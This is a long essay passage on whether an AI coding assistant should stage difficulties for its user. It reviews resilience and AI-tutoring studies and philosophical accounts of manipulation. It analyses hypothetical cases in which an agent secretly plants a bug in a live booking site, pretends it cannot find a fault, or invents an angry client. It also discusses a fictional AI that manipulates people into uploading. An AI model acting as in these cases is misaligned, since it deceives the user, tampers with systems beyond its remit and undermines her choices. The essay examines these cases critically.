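People often say that hardship made them who they are. If they are right, that would support staging adversity as well as puzzles. Supporters of this idea most often cite the 2010 study *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*, in which Seery, Holman and Silver asked 2,398 American adults which of 37 kinds of bad event they had ever lived through. The participants were randomly chosen from a panel that resembled the national population. The list included a parent's death, divorce, assault and flood, and people could report up to four instances of each. The median was seven events, and 8.1% reported none. Three later surveys over about 18 months measured distress, trouble with everyday functioning, symptoms of post-traumatic stress and satisfaction with life.

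Seery and colleagues found that people with more past adversity did worse overall on all four measures. But when they fitted a curve instead of a straight line, they found that people with a few bad events did better than people with none, and those with two to four tended to do best. Life satisfaction rose by 0.34 standard deviations per standard deviation of adversity at the low end of the curve and fell at about the same rate at the high end. People with some past adversity also suffered less from new misfortunes than people with none or a great deal.

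The upward part of the curve depends on comparisons with the 194 people who reported no adversity. Their average age was 44, and few people reach that age without a bereavement, a serious illness in the family or any other event on such a long list. Some of them may have rushed through the questions. They also rated themselves less conscientious than people with two to four events did, and careless answers tend to fall near the middle of a scale, which would look like poor mental health in a mostly healthy sample. Seery and colleagues found the same curve after controlling for personality, so carelessness can't fully explain it without some further assumption. But when they used the raw scores, the advantage of low adversity over none was no longer significant for distress (p = 0.16).

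Later studies have mostly failed to find the curve. Hirch (2026), in *The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course*, looked for it among 5,064 people from an English study of ageing, using 22 kinds of event chosen with the help of a similar questionnaire. Hirch found a straight line instead. Each additional kind of event went with 30% higher odds of depressive symptoms, and more events went with lower life satisfaction. Hirch's measure was coarser because it counted each kind of event only once. Seery and colleagues had warned that coarse counts can hide the difference between no adversity and a little. But *Introducing two types of psychological resilience* also found that a curve fit its data no better than a line. *Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience* found no benefit from moderate adversity either, though it mentions another team's study that did find a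 curve.

There is somewhat better evidence for the idea that past adversity softens the effect of new adversity. Kok, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Steeling or Sensitizing?*, followed 2,069 older Dutch adults for up to 16 years and found that the more bad events people had experienced, the less a new one added to their depressive symptoms. However, people with more past events still tended to have more symptoms overall. *Sensitization or inoculation* reports contrary evidence. In one of its two samples, chronic stress was most closely tied to neuroticism, a tendency towards distress, among people with moderate early adversity, who should be the best protected according to the inoculation theory.

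Many survivors report having grown, but their reports are hard to interpret. Science News' *The idea that many people grow following trauma may be a myth* describes researchers who call such findings "largely illusory", partly because the surveys ask people to judge how much they have changed, and most people are bad at that. *Does growth require suffering?* (2019) avoided the problem by combining 122 studies that measured people repeatedly over time. Self-esteem, relationships and the sense of mastery tended to improve after both good and bad major events, and there was no general evidence that bad events had the stronger effect. In most of the studies with a control group, people who had been through the event did not differ significantly from people who hadn't.

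### Why this evidence doesn't support causing adversity

An assistant would have little reason to cause adversity even if the curve in Seery's data is real and a little adversity does make people more resilient. About 69% of the sample had already had five or more bad events, which is beyond the range with the best outcomes. So for most adults, the curve would predict a worse life after one more misfortune.

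The events were also very different from anything an agent would stage. Bereavements made up 39.5% of them, and no one knows how the effects of planted bugs compare with those of a parent's death. The study also had no group whose misfortunes a well-meaning friend had secretly arranged. Seery and colleagues suggest that some kinds of events may do more harm because they raise questions of unfairness and injustice, and a person who discovered that a setback was staged would have good reason to ask such questions.

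The best causal evidence comes from animals. Seery and colleagues cite experiments in which young monkeys exposed to occasional stress coped better with new stress later than monkeys that had none. In another experiment they cite, infant monkeys that could control the delivery of their food and water later showed less fear than monkeys that couldn't. If confidence comes from control, an obstacle that Lena can refuse, postpone or make easier should do her more good than one she can't control.

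Seery and colleagues write that no one should read their results as endorsing intentional exposure to trauma. Exercises that Lena has asked for don't require such an endorsement, because their justification doesn't depend on her losing anything.

### Does AI take the difficulty away?

An assistant can fix the double-booking bug in seconds, so Lena doesn't need to fix it herself, but she still can. People still play chess decades after programs surpassed the best human players. If people can keep doing difficult things whenever they like, nobody needs to stage difficulties for them.

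A finding by Inzlicht and colleagues complicates this reply. People give more to a charity when raising the money takes effort, but they are less likely to join an effortful fundraiser when there is an obvious effortless way to raise money for the same cause. The researchers conclude that effort feels meaningless when there is an obvious easy alternative. Chess doesn't have this problem because a player wants to win by the rules, and using a computer's move would not give her that. Lena's debugging is more like the fundraiser because she wants a site that works.

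In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case, asking what people would do in a world where machines did everything better. He suggests that people could create artificial purposes by setting themselves goals, as golfers do, that only their own effort can meet. He also thinks that some purposes would survive because they involve other people and their traditions. If Lena's mother wants a cake that Lena has baked herself, no machine can bake it. Such purposes give people something hard to do without anyone having to deceive them about why it needs doing.

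Suits had imagined a similar world, in which games are what remains worth doing once people have everything they need. But at the end of his book, the hero foresees that people will decide a life of mere games is not worth living, and will start to pretend that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that problems solved long ago still need solving. If people can enjoy a struggle only when they believe it is necessary, telling them that it isn't will spoil it. This is the strongest motive for hiding that a challenge was engineered.

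Chess players and climbers show that not everyone is like that, and it would take experiments to find out how many people are. For now, Lena also faces plenty of difficulty that her agent didn't create, including clients to please, decisions that only she can make, and faults that the agent can't find. Natural difficulty may be getting rarer in programming while her life as a whole contains as much as ever.

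### Obstacles that someone else arranged

A climber at an indoor wall faces an obstacle that somebody designed for her, and a rope will catch her if she slips. She can still achieve something by reaching the top, so an obstacle can be artificial, well matched to a person and safe without losing its value. The rope protects her from injury, but if she falls, she has not finished the climb.

If a sparring partner secretly holds back, the boxer's effort is real, but she wins because he lets her. In *Achievements, luck and value*, Pritchard compares an Olympic champion who beats a strong field with one who wins by luck because her rivals can't compete, and only the first has the achievement that people admire. The sparring partner weakens the competition on purpose, while in Pritchard's example this happens by luck. The boxer has still achieved something, such as ten hard rounds, but less than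 she believes. If he tells her that he is boxing at half strength, she gets the same training and an accurate idea of how good she is.

A benefactor can stand ready to prevent someone's failure without spoiling their success, but if the benefactor solves the problem for them, the success isn't theirs. Suppose Lena's agent plans to remove the bug at midnight if she hasn't found it. If she finds it at nine, the plan has made no difference to how she found it, and the repair is hers. Similarly, an archer who hits the target gets the credit even if a helpful wind would have corrected a bad shot. But if the agent quietly deletes the bug at 11:55 and lets her think her last edit worked, she has achieved nothing, because her skill did not cause the repair. A well-timed hint falls between these two cases and leaves her with part of the achievement.

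The stakes of a struggle also matter. An artificial obstacle can have real consequences, though a person can put in real effort even when nothing is at stake beyond the challenge itself.

| Obstacle | Is the effort real? | What depends on the result? | Does the person know that someone arranged it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor climbing wall | Yes | Whether she completes the climb | Yes |
| Partner who secretly holds back | Yes | Her idea of how good she is | No |
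| Nozick's experience machine | No, she only seems to act | Nothing outside the machine | Not once she is inside |
| The storm in *The Truman Show* | Yes | His life | He suspects it |
| Case D on the live site | Yes | Guests' rooms and her reputation | No |
| Case D on a secret copy of the site | Yes | Nothing, though she thinks otherwise | No |

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described an experience machine that would give a person any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they had done them. The engineered challenge in Case D differs from the machine because Lena actually finds a fault in real code and could do it again.

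*The Truman Show* (1998) is a better comparison. Truman Burbank has lived since birth in a giant television studio, surrounded by actors, without knowing it. The producers faked his father's drowning so that he would be afraid of the water and never leave. When he finally sails away, the director sends a storm that nearly kills him. Truman's courage in the storm is as real as anyone's, and crossing the water is an achievement on Bradford's account. But he has always lacked a true understanding of his situation and of the people in it, and no amount of effort could make up for that. Lena would lack the same understanding in Case E, where the agent invents an angry client.

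In Case D, the agent could plant the bug in the live site or in a copy. If it uses the live site, Lena's repair really does protect her guests, but only from a danger the agent created. If it uses a copy, nobody can get hurt, but she mistakenly believes she rescued the weekend. The agent could avoid both the risk and the false belief by using a copy and telling her so. Her effort would still be real, and the exercise would be much the same as Case A, in which she asks for harder problems.

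### Worlds run by a benevolent AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took up the same questions in his "Fun Theory" essays, published in 2008 and 2009. In *High Challenge* he argues that life should not always become easier, for the same reason that video games should not, and that a better future would replace dull work with more rewarding work. But in *Free to Optimize* he prefers a world with better rules, which people can understand and use to steer their own lives, to one in which a powerful being, such as a superintelligent AI, keeps stepping in on their behalf. On this view, a helper that improves Lena's tools and lets her choose her own projects does more for her than one that designs her evenings for her.

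In the novella *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, an AI called CelestAI is built to run an online game based on *My Little Pony*, with the goal of satisfying human values "through friendship and ponies". She persuades people to let her upload their minds into her world, where she gives them friends, puzzles and setbacks suited to each person. Their efforts are real, because they solve the puzzles themselves, and they are deeply satisfied. Readers still disagree about whether the story describes a paradise or a catastrophe.

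A hedonist would find little to object to in CelestAI's world. Other readers will notice that she is willing to manipulate people to get the consent she needs to upload them. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real systems, but it shows that people could still disagree about whether a staged struggle is good for someone even if it satisfied them completely. The challenges fit the residents perfectly, but the residents can no longer check whose purposes those challenges serve.

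### Who should choose the obstacle

The remaining question is whether an assistant that can stage obstacles for a user should do so. Staging one for her own good without asking her is a form of paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices to benefit her.

The best case for a staged struggle starts from the law of least work. People tend to avoid effort when given the choice, but are sometimes glad afterwards that they made it. Lena may sincerely want to become a better programmer and still ask for the answer every time because she is busy whenever she hits a bug. An agent that makes her work for the answer would be serving a goal she already has, which is easier to defend than giving her a new one. Parents, teachers and coaches do this constantly. Surprise may also be part of the benefit, since people can't practise reacting to an unexpected emergency if they scheduled it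 themselves.

John Stuart Mill's classic reply in *On Liberty* (1859) is that a person usually knows her own circumstances better than anyone who would interfere, and that she exercises her judgement only by making choices. The earlier example of the phone call that the agent never heard supports the first point. Perfectionists have a particular reason to accept the second. If a good life exercises human capacities, the capacity to choose what to struggle with is one of the most important, and an agent that secretly makes this choice trains Lena's persistence but takes away a chance to exercise her judgement. Coaches can answer Mill in a way that the agent in Case D cannot, because an athlete knows that she has a coach and can leave.

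Suits's definition leads to a stronger objection. If an unnecessary obstacle is valuable because a person takes it on voluntarily, then imposing it removes that value. A climber who refuses a helicopter is enjoying her sport, while one whose helicopter someone has secretly sabotaged is stranded, even if both climb the same route with the same effort.

This objection can't cover every case, because people also value struggles they never chose. Someone who has recovered from a serious illness may count her recovery among the most important things she has done, and Bradford's account explains why, since the difficulty and the competence were real. But people can value how they dealt with a misfortune without approving of someone causing it. If she learned that a friend had deliberately infected her to build her character, she could reasonably end the friendship and still be proud of recovering.

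What remains of the argument is a much stronger case for offering difficulty than for hiding it. In Case A, Lena gets the effort, the skill and the achievement, and she also gets to choose. In Case B, where the agent openly holds back the answer, she at least knows enough to object. Case D adds only her belief that the trouble arose naturally. That belief might make her try harder or care more, and for some people it might make the work feel like a real struggle rather than a chore. To justify D, the developer would have to show that this benefit exists and outweighs the risk to the site, the false belief and the loss of choice.

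Case F, in which Lena agreed in advance to occasional surprises, is the most promising attempt to keep both the surprise and the choice. She has accepted an unnecessary obstacle because it is an obstacle, as Suits requires, though she doesn't know which of her problems is the staged one. She is roughly like someone who signs up for a murder-mystery weekend. The arrangement is a game only as long as she can recognise its limits, and she can't do that when the fault is hidden in a site that takes real bookings.

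## What people gain when an assistant holds back help

An assistant can make its user work by giving her less help than it could, rather than by planting a bug. Lena's agent does this in Case B when it offers a hint and says it is holding back the answer. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly than any other way an assistant might create a challenge, mostly on students and mostly by checking what they could do afterwards without help.

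The usual argument for holding back help is that some difficulties are "desirable", which is the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's term for conditions that slow a learner's performance now but improve what she retains later. Spacing practice over several days is a standard example. The learner forgets some of the material between sessions and has to work to recall it, so she does worse in each session than if she had crammed, but she remembers more a month later.

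Plenty of difficulties only slow people down. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran into some while preparing an experiment on how programmers learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. In a pilot with 20 people, 90% of those using AI finished both tasks within 35 minutes, compared with 60% of those working without it. Screen recordings showed several of them stuck on Python's rules for formatting text and handling errors. These had nothing to do with Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about them before the main study.

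An obstacle designed to teach can still fail. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tried a "mastery" format for maths practice that aimed at three correct answers in a row. More students reached three in a row, but the format alone did not improve their results on a delayed test. The most encouraging delayed results came when the format included AI help, and those were only marginally significant.

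To find out whether a difficulty was desirable, researchers have to take the help away and test people later, because they can't tell from the effort a task takes or the score at the end of practice.

### Hints against answers

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known comparison, published in 2025, at a large high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the design. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, a second with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third with a version programmed to give hints but not the answer.

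KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17% worse on a test. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group and scored about the same on the test.

Holding back answers thus seems to have prevented the harm that the ordinary chatbot caused, but it didn't put students ahead of classmates who had no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot also solved fewer practice problems than students with the guarded one, even though they could get the answers. The guarded version presumably helped in some other way too, perhaps by being right more often.

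A second experiment tested withholding help more cleanly and got the opposite result. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook before a multiple-choice test that paid €0.25 per correct answer. Some had only the text, some also had an AI tutor throughout, and some had to read alone for ten minutes before the tutor became available. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that students who had to wait for the tutor would do better than those who had it throughout.

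Students who had the AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above the text-only group. Those who had to wait for it scored only 0.13 above that group, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two AI groups was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). Students who had waited sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor became available, and Fischer and colleagues think this disrupted their reading.

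The two results are compatible if the effect of withholding help depends on what the assistant withholds. In Turkey, the guarded chatbot withheld the solution to the problem the student was supposed to solve, so giving it would have replaced the exercise. In the economics experiment, students were trying to understand a chapter, and the tutor could explain a paragraph without doing the reading for them. The delay also lasted ten minutes whether or not a student was stuck, whereas a hint is at least based on something the student has tried.

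In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recorded how people chose to use an AI's help but did not vary how much help it gave. In three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, one group practised with a chatbot that would supply any answer on request, and the other practised without it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

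| Experiment | Problems solved afterwards, AI group | Problems solved afterwards, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants who had a chatbot could still solve enough to stay in. The second experiment instead screened people with a test before practice. People who had used the AI also skipped more of the final problems, although in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

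In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and people who had no AI solved 77%. As in Turkey, hints were better than answers but no better than working alone. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. The groups had similar scores beforehand, though that test had only three easy problems.

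The software showed the correct solution to anyone in either group who submitted a wrong answer, but people without the chatbot couldn't see a solution before trying. That suggests a mild form of withholding, in which the assistant asks for an attempt and then explains everything.

### Programmers learning something new

For their main study, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio and gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the complete code on request. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01) and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

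This study compares using AI with not using it, so it can't show that an assistant should give hints. The screen recordings suggest that people who use AI can learn in several ways, though the groups were tiny and participants chose their own methods.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Had it find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
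| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts in effect withheld the code from themselves, and they lost little time by doing so. The two people who scored best had the full solution from the start. Two people are too few to prove anything, but their scores are a reason to doubt that an assistant must withhold the answer for its user to learn. The user may only need to do some work on the answer after getting it.

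Fischer, Liu and Shen and their colleagues all tested people within minutes of practice, but a desirable difficulty is supposed to help later. Their tests could have missed a benefit that takes a week to appear, or recorded a harm that would have faded by then.

### Three trials that did not vary the withholding

Three much larger trials from 2026 tested AI tutors in real courses. None randomly varied how much the tutor held back, so they can't show whether holding back helped.

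Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on eight weeks of maths lessons in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 classrooms used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that asks students questions instead of solving problems for them. It asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. Maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, takes the data as a sign that this approach works. But the other classrooms had no AI, and the lessons with Gemini also included work in pairs and a class discussion led by the teacher. The study didn't test a version of Gemini that gave answers freely, which might have done worse or just as well.

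*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Randomly chosen grades spent their remedial maths sessions on the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which withholds answers and asks guiding questions. Students in these grades gained slightly more than those in other grades, and the difference was about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Most students hardly used Khanmigo. The median student sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use Khanmigo as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

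The third trial found that access to an AI tutor lowered students' grades. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, explains that 15 of 30 instructors were randomly assigned to add the university's AI assistant to their courses. Among sections of the same course, grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, finds it hard to believe that the assistant lowered whole classes' grades that much, because only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it.

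| Trial | Comparison | Effect | Could it isolate withholding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | A tutor that mostly asks questions, against ordinary lessons | +0.26 standard deviations in maths | No, because no classroom had a tutor that gave answers |
| Tennessee | Khan Academy with a tutor that withholds answers, against the usual remedial teaching | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year | No, for the same reason, and students seldom used the tutor |
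| Maryland | Access to an assistant, against no access | −0.37 in grades within the same course | No, because instructors chose the mode and nearly all left it on direct answers |

Maryland came closest to running the experiment that the field needs to settle the question. Its assistant had one mode that answered directly and another that guided students towards the answer, but the researchers let instructors choose the mode, and only two instructors had the guiding mode on at the end of the term. The university would have had that experiment if it had assigned the modes at random and got more students to use the tool.

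A newer trial has the same gap. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, when instructors designed their own uses of AI. This is good evidence that AI can help students learn when teachers plan how to use it, but the estimate combines all the instructors' designs.

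### Feeling that one has learned

If Lena's developer skips the tests and just asks users whether the hints helped, there is reason to distrust their answers. In 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues published an experiment in which physics students at Harvard were taught the same material either through polished lectures or in classes where they had to work on problems themselves. Students in the active classes did better on the test afterwards but felt they had learned less. People tend to mistake the ease of following a smooth explanation for understanding, while someone who has just struggled with a problem is very aware of what she doesn't know.

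AI answers may produce the same illusion. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a study of 26,000 Chinese students. The researchers describe a "deceptive sense of fluency", because AI makes homework feel effortless. The study compared students who used AI with students who didn't, so some of the 20% gap in exam scores may reflect differences between the students who choose to use AI and those who don't. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* (rojasc) describes a university class in which students with access to AI reported greater confidence and a better grasp of the concepts, and rated the course higher. Students with and without access expected similar grades. A developer who had only these ratings couldn't tell which group understood more. Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) quotes a remark that students "don't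 seem to realize that they're using it as a crutch".

However, holding back help doesn't always annoy people, and people aren't always wrong about what they have learned. In Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers, the group without AI reported learning more than the group with it, and had learned more. Both groups said they enjoyed the task. In Sierra Leone, teachers reported that students rushed to class for a tutor that hardly ever gave them an answer. A user who is learning could therefore give an assistant a high or low rating. If developers train the assistant on these ratings, it will learn to give hints to the users who like them, who are a different group from the users who benefit.

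Lena's agent could instead give her a similar bug a week later, without help, which would also let her see her own progress.

### Study modes

The large AI companies already offer modes designed for learning, though not all of them hold back help. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has Learning and Explanatory modes, ChatGPT has Study Mode, and Google has Guided Learning. In Claude Code, Explanatory mode does the whole job and explains its choices along the way, while Learning mode leaves small pieces of the code for the user to write.

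In consumer products, users normally turn the mode on themselves. When OpenAI launched Study Mode in July 2025, people chose it from a menu and could turn it off mid-conversation, so they could get the answer within seconds if they wanted it. In schools and universities, teachers or the provider often make the choice. Teachers in Sierra Leone built their lessons around Guided Learning, instructors at Maryland set the mode for the whole class, and Khan Academy configured Khanmigo to withhold answers from everyone. Students used to have to click to open the Khanmigo window, but in January 2026 Khan Academy began opening it by default.

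Assistants designed to withhold answers also sometimes give them. Even with Guided Learning on, Gemini gave a direct solution in about one in fifty messages. Axios reported that some teachers who tested Khanmigo in New Jersey had complained to the New York Times that it tended to give answers away, sometimes wrong ones. Students can also get around any of these modes by using another chatbot.

The user learns from the mode's name and description that she will get guidance before answers, but individual replies don't show what the assistant would otherwise have said. This general notice is probably enough for most people, because they can recognize a hint and infer that the assistant knows more than it has told them.

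### Cases A, B and C as ways to learn

If Lena turns on a study mode or asks for exercises (Case A), she can choose an evening when she has time. In Case B the agent chooses the moment, though she can tell it the timing is bad.

In case C, the agent pretends that it can't find the bug. Even apart from the deception, this is a worse way to teach Lena than B, because an agent that claims not to know where the bug is can't give her a well-aimed hint without exposing the pretence. The experiments offer some support for hints and for making people try first, but C leaves her without a tutor or a solution at the end. C could also discourage her. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that people persist partly because independent work has taught them what they are capable of. If Lena believes that a capable AI failed to find the bug, she may give up on a problem that she could have solved in twenty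 minutes.

No experiment has compared open withholding with feigned inability, so this argument is an inference from how hints work. An educational defense of C would need evidence that people try harder when they believe help is unavailable, and that the extra effort makes up for the hints they lose.

### When a hint serves Lena better than a fix

The double-booking bug is a good one to learn from. Suppose the site checks whether a room is free, then records the booking a moment later. If two guests book in the same second, both checks find the room free and both bookings go through. The agent could ask Lena what happens when two people book at once, point her to the right file if she is still stuck, and then show her how to make the database refuse the second booking.

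Whether that is better for her than an immediate fix depends first on whether she wants to learn this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hint takes her 40 extra minutes tonight and saves her 15 minutes on each later bug of the same kind. After three such bugs, she has saved more time than she spent. A guesthouse owner who built one website and never meant to build another would not recover the 40 minutes. The same goes for parts of Lena's work that she doesn't want to master, such as a tax form she fills in once.

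The problem also has to be one Lena can solve with help. Teachers use "scaffolding" to mean temporary support that shrinks as the learner improves, and *AI-Enabled Serious Games* explains that it should aim at tasks a learner can manage with guidance but not yet alone. If the fault is inside the payment company's system, where Lena can't look, hints won't help her find it. If she has never worked with a database, a question about simultaneous bookings may mean nothing to her. In the Sierra Leone trial, students who started with stronger maths gained more from the tutor's questions, whereas in the economics experiment, where the tutor explained things freely, weaker students gained more. The two trials differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but an agent that isn't sure how much Lena knows should probably start by explaining more.

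Finally, Lena has to have time for the delay. Four of the 26 programmers who worked without AI in Shen and Tamkin's study ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. The programmers were paid a flat fee and had nothing else at stake. If Lena's site opens for summer bookings at eight tonight, she could lose guests if she runs out of time too, so the agent should give her the fix. It can still offer the lesson tomorrow by asking her to explain why the fix works.

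The agent can't reliably tell from her code whether she wants to learn, how much she knows or what is due tonight, but in Case B it can ask her.

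## When staging an obstacle becomes manipulation

In Case C, the agent can't ask Lena whether she would rather have the answer, because it is pretending not to have it. Many people would call that manipulation. They would surely say the same of Case E, where the agent invents an angry client, but not of Case A, where Lena gets the harder exercises she asked for. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and their definitions classify some of the cases differently.

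The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of which kinds of influence are manipulative from that of when manipulation is wrong. A developer who defends a staged obstacle by pointing to its benefits can easily confuse the two.

### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Someone who persuades Lena gives her arguments or incentives and leaves the choice to her. Someone who coerces her removes every acceptable option but one, but she knows what is happening. Someone who manipulates her interferes with her decision without her noticing, so she doesn't fully understand why she acted as she did. Susser and colleagues base the distinction on whether she is aware of the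 influence, not on whether she decides rationally.

Susser and colleagues illustrate the difference between temptation and manipulation with a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her and she gives in, they have tempted her but not manipulated her, because she could see what they were doing. Suppose instead that her friends know she worries about her weight, and they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She stays sober. Susser and colleagues consider this manipulation, even though she agrees that staying sober is the better choice.

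People call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though they are hard to miss, which is a problem for the view that manipulation is covert. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator hides only the intention, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a policy paper that discusses how to define manipulation in law, treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation, and also takes a system's incentives and intent into account.

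On the second account, manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Taken literally, "bypasses" covers only such things as hypnosis and subliminal advertising, which excludes nearly all ordinary manipulation. Extending it to all non-rational influence would make wearing a suit to a job interview manipulative. The more promising versions hold that a manipulator works through the target's reasoning in order to impair it. In Massimo Renzo's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the manipulator deliberately interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This definition leaves open which of her reasons count.

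*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things a person has reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. This explains why a guilt trip is manipulative even when the victim sees it coming, since the manipulator is trying to make her feel more guilt than the situation warrants. The definition has more trouble explaining how nagging can be manipulative, since nagging needn't produce any faulty belief or emotion.

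Noggle uses the influencer's own norms, so a man who sincerely believes that the world ends on Friday doesn't manipulate the people he frightens. Anne Barnhill uses objective norms instead, and adds that falling short of them must be against the target's interests, either typically or in the circumstances. On her account, whether an act benefits the target can therefore affect whether it is manipulation.

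None of these accounts was written with a trained system in mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, propose four dimensions for describing manipulation by such systems. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective, which implies nothing about consciousness. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Harm is harder to define, but under one proposal they review, an act harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it.

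The four dimensions don't always occur together. A system may have an incentive that it never acts on, and covert influence may do no harm. Carroll and colleagues therefore offer the dimensions as parts from which people could build a definition, but do not choose one themselves.

### The accounts applied to Lena

| Case | Hidden influence | Subverted reasoning | Broken norms (Noggle) | Covertness | Likely harm |
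|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: exercises on request | No | No | No | None | Little |
| B: open withholding | No, if the agent is honest about why | No | No | Low | Lost time |
| C: feigned inability | Yes | Yes, on Renzo's version | Yes, a false belief about the agent | High | Lost time, needless self-doubt |
| D: planted bug that she enjoys fixing | Probably | Doubtful | Yes, but only about where the bug came from | High | Perhaps none on the night |
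| E: invented client | Yes | Yes | Yes, a false belief and undeserved guilt | High | Distress, perhaps a refund |

The table has no columns for incentive and intent because they depend mainly on how the developer built the agent. An agent rewarded for Lena's ratings has an incentive to do whichever of the five behaviours raises them. Intent is a little easier to infer in D and E, since an agent is unlikely to accidentally choose a fault, plant it and keep quiet about it, whereas the behaviour in C looks just like a real failure.

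B avoids manipulation only if the agent states its real purpose. Suppose it tells Lena that it is withholding the answer to help her learn, but its developer has trained it to bring her back for more sessions. She can see the obstacle but not its real purpose, and philosophers who consider hidden intentions manipulative would call that manipulation. If the agent withheld the answer in the last hour before a deadline, those who count non-coercive pressure as manipulation might object too.

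The accounts mostly agree that C is manipulation, though for different reasons. Lena believes the agent can't find the bug, so she sensibly looks for it herself, and nothing has literally bypassed her reasoning. But she has a good reason to press the agent for the answer, and it pretends so that she won't act on that reason, which is the sort of interference Renzo describes. For Noggle, her false belief is enough. Susser and colleagues would also ask what weakness the agent exploits. Lena is hardly at fault for believing what an assistant reports about its own abilities, but she has no way to check, and the agent takes advantage of that.

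C is worse than a teacher pretending not to know what seven times eight is, because the children know that the teacher knows and is inviting them to answer. If Lena's agent said "I wonder where that fault could be" in the same spirit, she would recognise a hint and the case would become B.

The accounts differ much more on D. Once the agent has planted the bug, Lena's site is broken. Her belief that it needs fixing is true, her worry about the weekend's guests is appropriate, and she has good reason to want it working. Susser and colleagues distinguish between changing a person's options and changing how she understands them. The agent in D changes Lena's options, as a manager does by openly offering overtime pay, but it does so in secret. Lena would probably feel manipulated if she found out, because she spent the evening serving a plan she knew nothing about. Yet it is hard to say what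 weakness the agent exploited, because it relied on her care for her guests, which is not obviously a weakness.

On Renzo's version, D is hardly manipulation, since Lena does what she has reason to do, and for the right reason. The only reason she can't respond to is that the agent could remove the bug in a second. Noggle's account applies because she believes the bug arose by accident, and the agent stays silent to keep her believing this. But that belief has almost no effect on her decision to fix the site, since she would have fixed it whatever the cause.

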